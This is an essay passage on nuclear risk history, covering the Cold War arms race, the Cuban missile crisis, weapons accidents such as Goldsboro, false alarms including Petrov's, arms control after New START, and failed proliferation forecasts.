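Groves's mistake shows that secrecy can make a government complacent, but a decade later it caused alarm. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to North America. American analysts could see little of what was happening inside the country, while Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. US intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

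The missile gap favored the United States. By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The actual number was about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly to catch up.

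Planning for the worst case is reasonable for each side separately, since an underestimate could lead to a country's destruction, while an overestimate costs only money. But the other side sees the new weapons and cannot know that they were built because of an overestimate.

Fear does not explain all of the buildup, however. In 1959 the United States had 15,468 warheads, according to NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, and 8,462 of them were non-strategic, meaning shorter-range weapons for uses such as battlefield fighting. The Soviet Union had 1,060 warheads in total. A government that feared a surprise attack might want a safety margin, but a lead of nearly fifteen to one suggests other motives as well.

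Part of the explanation is that the US army, navy and air force each wanted their own nuclear weapons and the budgets that came with them. The air force, which would operate most of the new long-range missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the army and navy gave lower ones. In his farewell address in January 1961, President Eisenhower warned about the combined political influence of the armed forces and the arms industry. These interests still exist. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that the new American Sentinel missile will cost about 81% more than first projected, and that officials dismissed apparently workable and potentially much cheaper alternatives before approving it. Fear of Russia can't easily explain the choice of the expensive option, though that alone doesn't prove that contractors or generals got their way.

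### The size and cost of the race

The table gives estimated world totals. The figures up to 1960 come from CNDP's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, and those for 1970 and 1980 are rounded. The peak and the latest count come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated for 2026. The 2013 figure comes from *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013).

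| Year | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 |
| 1950 | 374 |
| 1960 | 22,069 |
| 1970 | About 38,000 |
| 1980 | About 55,000 |
| 1986 (peak) | About 70,300 |
| 2013 | More than 17,000 |
| 2026 | About 12,187 |

Kristensen and Norris estimate that states built more than 125,000 warheads between 1945 and 2013. The United States built 53% of them, the Soviet Union and Russia 44%, and all other countries 3%, so the race was overwhelmingly between two governments. About 2,100 of today's warheads are on high alert.

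*Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, found that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars on nuclear weapons and related programs from 1940 to 1996, or 29% of its military spending over those years. Only about 7% went to making the bombs and warheads. Most of the money went to the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried them, and to systems for command and defense. Nobody has a comparable figure for the Soviet Union.

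### Attacking before a rival is ready

A state that is ahead in a race may be tempted to attack before its lead disappears. This is called a preventive attack, because it is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. The weaker side can promise to behave well once it catches up, but it has no way to bind itself to that promise, and the stronger side knows this.

Several prominent people proposed a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Groves argued in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for disarmament, wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviets refused international control. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the US Navy Secretary, Francis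 Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to bring about peace. President Truman's government disowned the speech. NSC-68, a secret policy review from that spring, had already rejected preventive war, arguing that Americans would find it morally repugnant and that it probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

Israel struck a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers these and other cases from 1942 to 2007 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attacks and serious plans were more likely if the two countries had fought each other before, if the one seeking nuclear weapons was highly autocratic, and if their foreign-policy interests were far apart.

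The 2025 strikes on Iran fit this pattern well. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22 with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel and Iran had already exchanged direct strikes in 2024, Iran's government is autocratic, and the two countries' interests are strongly opposed. But the case is a weak test of the theory, because Iran and Israel had long been the obvious candidates for such an attack.

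These attacks may also strengthen the motive they are supposed to remove. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Iraq had only drifted towards a weapons capability before Israel's 1981 strike, which led Saddam Hussein to start a larger secret program. After the 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to just below weapons grade. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Attacks during that war repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Middle Eastern oil, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

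### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the United States had about 27,400 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. American missiles in Turkey could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and in 1961 the United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba, a Soviet ally. In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba to protect the island and narrow the American nuclear lead. He sent them secretly, and his government lied about it.

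An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favored bombing them, and the military chiefs wanted an invasion to follow. Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it left Khrushchev time to reconsider, and he announced it on October 22. Most of the Soviet ships heading for Cuba stopped or turned back. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw the American missiles from Turkey.

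Leaders chose the deployment, the blockade and the settlement. Other parts of the crisis depended on things that one or both of them did not know:

| What happened | What leaders did not know |
|---|---|
| Kennedy's advisers considered an invasion | About 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate, with nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons |
| A Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba on October 27 and killed the pilot | Soviet officers on the island had fired without asking Moscow, though Washington assumed that Moscow had ordered it |
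| An American spy plane strayed over Siberia the same day | Neither leader had known about the flight until it was in trouble |
| US warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface | The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo |

By one account, the submarine's exhausted captain thought war might have started and ordered his crew to get the torpedo ready, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of firing it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

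The short-range weapons matter most for judging the danger. McNamara learned only in 1992, at a conference in Havana, that their warheads had reached Cuba. If American troops had landed, the Soviet commander would have had to choose between defeat and using the weapons. He had orders not to use them without Moscow's permission, but he might have lost contact with Moscow or decided he could not wait.

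Nuclear weapons stayed under control throughout the crisis, but control over other military operations was looser, as the two spy planes show. Kennedy and Khrushchev deserve some credit for their restraint. The American plan was to respond to the loss of a plane by attacking the site that had fired, but Kennedy held off when a plane was shot down. Good information does not explain the peaceful ending, because both men were wrong about important facts until the crisis was over.

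### What made the rivalry less dangerous

The most important change was second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. The first American submarine with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the Soviet Union had a comparable fleet by the end of the decade. An attacker could not find and destroy all of these submarines at once. In the earlier example, suppose striking first now reduces a country's losses only from 80 million to 78 million. Its leaders would then gain by striking first only if they were more than 97.5% sure that an attack was coming.

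Better communication also helped. During the crisis, diplomatic messages took hours to send and decode, and Khrushchev announced his final decision over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the first hotline. They signed a treaty that August to end nuclear testing in the air, in space and under water. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points to a longer shift in American policy, from threatening all-out nuclear war towards limiting arsenals and the spread of weapons.

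Arms control may have depended on timing as much as goodwill. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the 1946 Baruch Plan had failed because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. In 1946 only the United States had bombs, so any agreement would have either frozen its lead or taken it away.

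Second-strike capability did not end the race, though. The world had about 31,000 warheads in 1962 and more than twice as many in 1986. One reason is that each side kept working on ways to undermine the other's ability to retaliate. From 1970 the United States put several warheads on a single missile, each with its own target, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. In theory, one missile could then destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which again gave an advantage to whoever fired first. Missile defenses had a similar effect, because a defense that would not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited such defenses for that reason.

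Treaties probably deserve less credit for the later reductions than officials give them. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the vast majority of the cuts took place in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Kristensen and Norris note that the agreements traditionally did not require anyone to destroy warheads and did not cover short-range or stored weapons. But the treaties gave each side regular information about the other's forces, which reduced the guesswork that had produced the missile gap.

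### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on February 5, 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a while, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months passed without a new treaty. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

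On November 19 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated what Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and they set no timetable for the dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

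China has little reason to accept a cap, because it has about 620 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. But Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts, which may be a small sign of flexibility. Trump told an interviewer that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that he would find it hard to make large American reductions.

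The current buildup fits the security dilemma. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. They think its move to deploy some warheads, along with a new early-warning system, is apparently meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate, but Washington may see a country preparing to fight. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that all three powers are upgrading their forces to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence. Because New START has ended, Russia and the United States no longer publish the data it required, so each has more room to assume the worst. The number of warheads available for military use rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026, although the total, including retired weapons, is still falling.

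### Did deterrence keep the peace, or luck?

Some scholars think nuclear weapons have mainly prevented war. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that they make leaders cautious because the consequences of a mistake are so obvious, and that even their slow spread to more countries could be good for peace. Gaddis (1986), in *The Long Peace*, observed that the peace between the superpowers had lasted about as long as the long periods of peace in the nineteenth century, despite deep hostility between the two sides. He gave nuclear weapons much of the credit, along with the simplicity of a world with only two superpowers and the satellites that let each watch the other.

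The Cuban crisis offers some support for this view. Both leaders backed away from options that leaders in 1914 might have taken, because they feared nuclear war. But without nuclear weapons, there would have been no missiles in Cuba to fight over.

Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, found dangerous errors in how the American military handled its weapons, including some during the 1962 alert, that senior officials often did not know about. He doubts that large organizations behave as rationally as Waltz's theory requires. Pelopidas (2017), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck*, argues that scholars and officials tend to count every peaceful outcome as a success for deterrence, and so have been too confident that leaders can manage nuclear crises. For thirty years, for example, people praised Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis without knowing that the Soviets had short-range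 nuclear weapons in Cuba.

Deterrence and luck are hard to separate, because deterrence works partly through risk. A deliberate nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is close to suicide, so a threat to launch one is not very believable. Leaders are more afraid that a crisis will get out of hand. Nuclear weapons would frighten them less without that possibility, but as long as it exists, a crisis may eventually escalate beyond their control.

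As a rough calculation, suppose that without the bomb the great powers would have fought a war every 50 years that killed 50 million people, or an average of a million deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons prevent all such wars but create a risk of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million. The bomb then saves lives overall only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 1 in 500. The superforecasters' figure of about 1 in 2,000 is well below that, while the experts' median forecast for 2045 works out to about 1 in 400 a year, slightly above it. Those forecasts include smaller nuclear wars, so the comparison makes the bomb look more dangerous than it would if they counted only wars that killed 500 million. But the example also favors Waltz by assuming that the bomb prevents every conventional war between great powers and that nothing else would have made such wars rarer after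 1945.

Nuclear-armed states sometimes fight each other. India and Pakistan fought around Kargil in 1999. They fought again in 2025, when India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, according to Kimball's article for the Arms Control Association. Waltz's supporters can fairly reply that both conflicts stayed small, but his critics can answer that such an attack is a gamble that a cautious government should avoid.

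If Waltz and Gaddis are even partly right, war between states, the most feared nuclear risk, may also have been the best managed. Governments spent trillions of dollars to deter attack, and later built hotlines and negotiated treaties to keep crises from escalating. The forecasts that rank state war above terrorism describe the danger that remains after all this work. Without these efforts, the danger from war would presumably have been larger, although some of them, such as building thousands of extra warheads, also made any potential war deadlier.

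## How did nuclear accidents and false alarms stay short of catastrophe?

Engineers reduced the risk of accidental nuclear explosions mainly by changing the weapons, but keeping a false warning from leading to an attack depended much more on the people who read it.

### Bombs in crashed aircraft

The Pentagon's official list has 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, including crashes, fires and lost bombs. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (Center for Defense Information, 1981) reprints the list with comments. None of the accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion. In several, the conventional explosive inside the bomb went off but did not start a nuclear reaction.

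The number of recorded accidents depends on what officials chose to count. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) notes that the Pentagon's 1968 list had 17 accidents, its 1977 list had 27, and its final list omits four accidents with Thor missiles in 1962. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* mentions a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in some kind of incident between 1950 and 1968. The Soviet Union never published a comparable list.

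The lack of a nuclear explosion in 32 accidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the early 1950s, crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they needed it. In 12 of the first 13 accidents on the list, the capsule was missing or outside the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. At least two later cases were similar, which leaves at most 18 accidents in which one could have happened. By the rule of three, no nuclear explosions in 18 accidents is compatible with a chance of up to about 17% per accident.

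In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material permanently inside and so were ready to use at once. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the long-range bombers, began keeping some armed planes in the air so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground.

On January 24, 1961, one of these planes broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to a Sandia laboratory report summarized in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the breakup pulled the safety pins out of the first bomb and started its power supply. Its parachute opened, the remaining arming steps followed, and the impact triggered the firing signal, but the bomb didn't detonate because one switch was still set to "safe". The second bomb fell without a parachute,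 so its main battery never started. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) quotes Sandia engineers who said that some people could describe the first bomb as working exactly as its designers intended, while others could say that a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. That kind of switch had moved by mistake in about 30 other incidents. Connecticut Public (2013) reports that Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, took the second view in a 1969 document.

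Both descriptions are accurate because of how safety devices combine. If a bomb has six devices that fail for separate reasons, and each fails in one accident out of ten, all six should fail together only once in a million accidents. At Goldsboro, one event triggered most of the arming steps, because a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating plane goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose.

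Five years later, on January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares in Spain. Seven of the eleven crew members died. Of the four hydrogen bombs on board, one was recovered on land, and another sank in the sea, where the navy didn't retrieve it until April. The conventional explosives in the other two went off on impact and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another armed B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, causing similar contamination.

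SAC stopped flying armed bombers on alert that year. The Pentagon cites the two accidents, the cost of the flights, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack. So safety had some influence, but the flights ended only when the military needed them less.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always work when leaders order its use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), because measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. A bomb stored in pieces in a locked vault is very safe, but of little use against an enemy whose missiles arrive in half an hour.

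Sandia's engineers openly accepted this trade-off. A 1959 Sandia study, also published by the National Security Archive, concluded that absolute safety was impossible as long as weapons had to be ready, and that safety was a matter of "playing percentages". General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, wrote the same month that safety had to be balanced against reliability and quick reaction. He wanted to remove some of the safety equipment on his bombers, including the cords that pulled out the safety pins when a bomb dropped. His objection to the cords had some merit, because they later helped to arm the bombs at Goldsboro.

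Several changes made accidental nuclear explosions less likely. Designers shaped the explosive so that a blow or fire at one point would not produce a nuclear explosion. After the accidents of the 1960s, the government set a standard that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in an arsenal of 10,000 or more weapons should be at most one in a million a year. From 1977 new bombs included a "strong link", a switch that closes only when it receives a specific coded signal, and a "weak link", a part that fails early in a fire and disables the bomb. The strong link addresses the problem at Goldsboro because a crash is extremely unlikely to produce the right code.

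Electronic locks called permissive action links protect mainly against unauthorized use, by keeping a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little guarding them, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Many commanders disliked the idea, because a weapon would be useless in wartime if its code failed to arrive. The navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force denies this.

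Older bombs also stayed in service for years after engineers knew their faults. In the mid-1970s, a review by the Sandia laboratory could not establish how unsafe some weapons would be in a fire or crash. Senior officials reasoned that no bomb had exploded by accident, so they could order more studies and wait for better weapons. Sandia then listed four types that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but Sandia was still worried about the same four types in 1986.

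### Alarms on American screens

The United States looks for attacking missiles with satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars, which then track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of conference call for judging a warning.

| Conference | Who joins | How often |
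|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 78 for possible threats in 1979, plus 1,544 routine ones |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers | Four in 1979 and the first half of 1980 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | Never |

Barrett and colleagues report 43 to 255 display conferences a year for possible threats from 1977 to 1983, the years with public records. In March 1978, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been only seven false alarms since 1960, and that the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system, had never had any confidence in those alarms. The two counts differ so much because they use different thresholds, so someone can make the system look dangerous or safe by choosing which one to cite.

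On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with over 200 missiles coming from submarines alone. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had fed a simulated attack into the live display, and NORAD never managed to reproduce the fault. This account differs from the usual explanation, which is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake.

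The satellites and radars themselves showed nothing. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter, in a memo that Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that officers noticed contradictions within a minute, dismissed the warning in under six minutes, and put no nuclear forces on higher alert. But Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles did go on full alert, and according to the headline of a later National Security Archive document release, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown's account deserves some suspicion because he was reassuring a president about his own department, but nobody disputes that the warning did not reach the president.

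Seven months later, on June 3, 1980, a faulty chip caused another false warning of an attack. NORAD continually sent test messages to the other command posts in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. SAC's bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers differed between command posts and the sensors detected no missiles. The fault recurred on June 6, when NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the cause.

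During one of these alarms, a 3 a.m. call woke Brzezinski with a report of 2,200 missiles. A minute before he planned to call the president, his assistant called back to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House staff, dates the first call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and came from a fault that turned zeros into twos, which could easily produce 2,200.

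### Petrov's decision

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and radar did not confirm the launches. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

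The 1983 alarm came at a worse time than the 1979 one. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior officials feared an American first strike, and that the KGB's main task since 1981 had been to watch for signs of one. The warning system was also new, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in a system's life.

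Petrov did not control any missiles, and officers above him would have had to believe the warning before it reached the leaders, though popular accounts such as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) tend to say that he alone prevented a launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, class the Petrov incident as equivalent to an American threat assessment conference, one level below the call that brings in the president. The only alarm they know of that reached a president was in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar like a missile from an American submarine, and Boris Yeltsin had to consider whether to retaliate.

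### From alarms to a yearly probability

Barrett and colleagues estimate how often such alarms would lead to war by treating them as random events with a constant average rate and multiplying that rate by the chance of each later step towards a launch.

False alarms are more dangerous when leaders have less time to check them. In the model, if a check takes y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e<sup>−w/y</sup>. With an average check of 3.5 minutes and 16 minutes to decide, that chance is about 1%. A missile from a submarine near the coast may leave almost no time, which raises the chance to close to 100%. At the average alarm rate in the data, each side would see about eight alarms in a 20-day crisis, so at least one could easily remain unresolved.

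The model's results for the yearly chance of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia are:

| | If leaders might also launch in calm periods | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

These numbers rest on very little evidence about what leaders would do. For calm periods, the model starts by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusts for one case, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995. This gives an average probability of one in three. The model includes no applicable case for crises, so the average there stays at one half.

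I suspect these are much too high.

In Barrett and colleagues' model, the average chance of a crisis is about 2.7% a year, so a 1% yearly chance of war would mean that nearly 40% of crises end in a mistaken launch. In the Cuban missile crisis, the main real example, there were several false warnings and nobody launched. The model's median of 0.9% a year is about four times the rate implied by the experts Williams and colleagues surveyed, although the experts' rate covered every nuclear-armed state. Barrett and colleagues concede that some inputs are probably too high, but point out that the model also omits many ways for things to go wrong.

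The model is more useful for comparing causes and remedies. Ordinary false alarms produce serious warnings at least ten times as often as terrorist attacks do. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall by about two-thirds, because leaders would have more time to check a warning.

### Must complex systems fail?

Two theories differ on how well organizations can prevent accidents with dangerous technology. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems, however careful the staff. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that some organizations run hazardous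 systems with remarkably few accidents. They credited backup systems, constant training, learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. He expected the Berkeley theory to do better because there had been no accidental nuclear war, but the details of the record moved him towards Perrow's.

The 1979 alarm gives some support to both views. Independent sensors exposed the error within minutes, which is how backup systems should work. But the military had had 17 years to learn from a similar mistake. On October 28, 1962, the last day of the Cuban crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Four months after the 1979 alarm, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), a radar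 test again led NORAD to mistake a simulated target for a real one, though at a site that was not yet in service.

Backups can also add to the danger. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was monitoring the early-warning radar there so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. If one of its bombs had exploded, the blast might have destroyed the radar and looked exactly like the attack the plane was supposed to rule out. Sandia's 1959 study had warned that an accident might be mistaken for the start of a war.

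The Berkeley theory better explains what happened after 1979. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* reports that NORAD built a separate site for testing software, away from the live system. After June 1980, NORAD also changed the format of its test messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to other command posts, which they couldn't see before. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognized the machines' errors.

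Petrov's case is harder to assign to either theory. The Berkeley researchers would expect a well-run organization to trust experienced people on the spot, and Petrov was one. But if the outcome depended on which officer was on duty that night, the organization was not very reliable. The full record probably supports a middle position, that errors were as common as Perrow would predict but the safeguards against the worst outcome worked better than his theory suggests. In most incidents, the Union of Concerned Scientists observes, only one or two things went wrong, and a catastrophe would have required several.

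### Why false alarms were dangerous

A false alarm can cause a nuclear war only if somebody is ready to fire in response. The United States and the Soviet Union kept missiles ready to launch within minutes because they feared a surprise attack, and the same fear drove the arms race. Without that fear, a faulty chip at NORAD would have posed no risk of nuclear war.

Hostility also changed how officers read the evidence. Blair found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about how likely an attack was, and that any two could justify high confidence in a warning. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, which is why Barrett and colleagues assume that one sensor is then enough. In 1979, by contrast, relations were calm enough that officers doubted the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear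 False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

Rivalry gave governments a motive to keep their missiles on high alert, but they still chose how far to go. For decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, despite hostile relations with the United States and later with the Soviet Union as well, so its leaders would have had little to launch in response to a false alarm. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, the risk falls by about half if both sides lower their alert half of the time, although this follows almost directly from the assumption that a false alarm does no harm while forces are off alert.

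Accidental explosions depend less on rivalry than false alarms do. A bomb that went off in North Carolina would have killed people there whether or not the Soviet Union existed, and many of the accidents on the Pentagon's list happened while planes were only moving weapons between bases. Still, the bombers at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule were in the air because of the Soviet threat, and the arms race put tens of thousands of weapons in places where accidents could happen.

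### What obedience would remove

An obedient weapon always works when ordered and never otherwise. American bombs did not fully meet that standard in 1961, and some still fell short in the 1980s. If they had, nobody would have needed to worry about the last switch at Goldsboro. Obedient AI would remove the same kind of danger.

Obedience would remove far fewer of the false alarms, because it would not make real signals any less misleading. Hart and Goldwater report that all 3,703 routine conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 came from sensors that had detected something real or from changes to the sensors. Computers and communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year. These faults were unusually serious, since they caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. The other two came from real events, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training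 launch. The satellites in Petrov's false alarm also detected real light.

Orders that leaders give in advance raise the same problem. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if an American strike killed the leadership. If the system lost contact with the leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Perimeter could have followed its instructions exactly and still started a war if something other than an American strike had met those conditions.

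A government also cannot make its rival's systems reliable. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no mistakes in such matters. Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, which might then alarm the Americans. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

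## Why have so few states, and no terrorists, obtained nuclear weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. For much of the nuclear age, experts expected many more, and after September 11, 2001, many also expected a terrorist nuclear bomb.

### Forecasts that failed

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, explains in Asterisk magazine that Kennedy was relying on a secret study from his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. The study named eight countries that might build a bomb by 1973. China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads, which it then dismantled. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built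 any.

Forecasters went wrong largely because they thought only a lack of technology was keeping countries from building nuclear weapons. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. That pattern was based on very few cases, and exceptions soon began to appear.

Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* (2010) collects other predictions of this kind, including a scientist's remark in 1974 that a nuclear explosion would kill a lot of people every four or five years. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that a terrorist nuclear attack somewhere in the world within a decade was more likely than not.

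*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) is the best-known survey from those years. Richard Lugar, a US senator who had co-written the law that paid to secure Soviet weapons, sent questions to 132 security experts and got 85 replies. The median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%. The mean was 29%, and four people put the chance at 100%.

| Forecast | What happened |
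|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963: 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | About seven |
| CIA, 1975: ten more countries with the potential and the incentive | Three more since then |
| Lugar's median, 2005: four new nuclear states in ten years | One at most (North Korea, which first tested in 2006) |
| Lugar's median, 2005: 20% chance of a nuclear attack in ten years | No attack |
| Allison, 2004: terrorist attack by the end of 2014 more likely than not | No attack |

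Lugar also asked who would be responsible if an attack happened. Of the 85 experts, 67 (79%) thought terrorists were more likely than a government. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, by contrast, rated first use by a state about a hundred times as likely as first use by a non-state group. The questions differ, and Lugar asked about likelihood rather than deaths, so his experts may still have expected war to kill more people than terrorism. But nobody used a nuclear weapon between 2005 and 2022, so no attack can explain such a large difference of opinion. This is a reason to worry about ranking nuclear risks by asking experts.

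One explanation is that the experts stood to gain from overstating the risk. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who argued at the time that arms experts tend to overstate risk because it makes their expertise more valuable. That might explain high estimates in general, but it explains the focus on terrorists less well, since experts on war between states have the same incentive.

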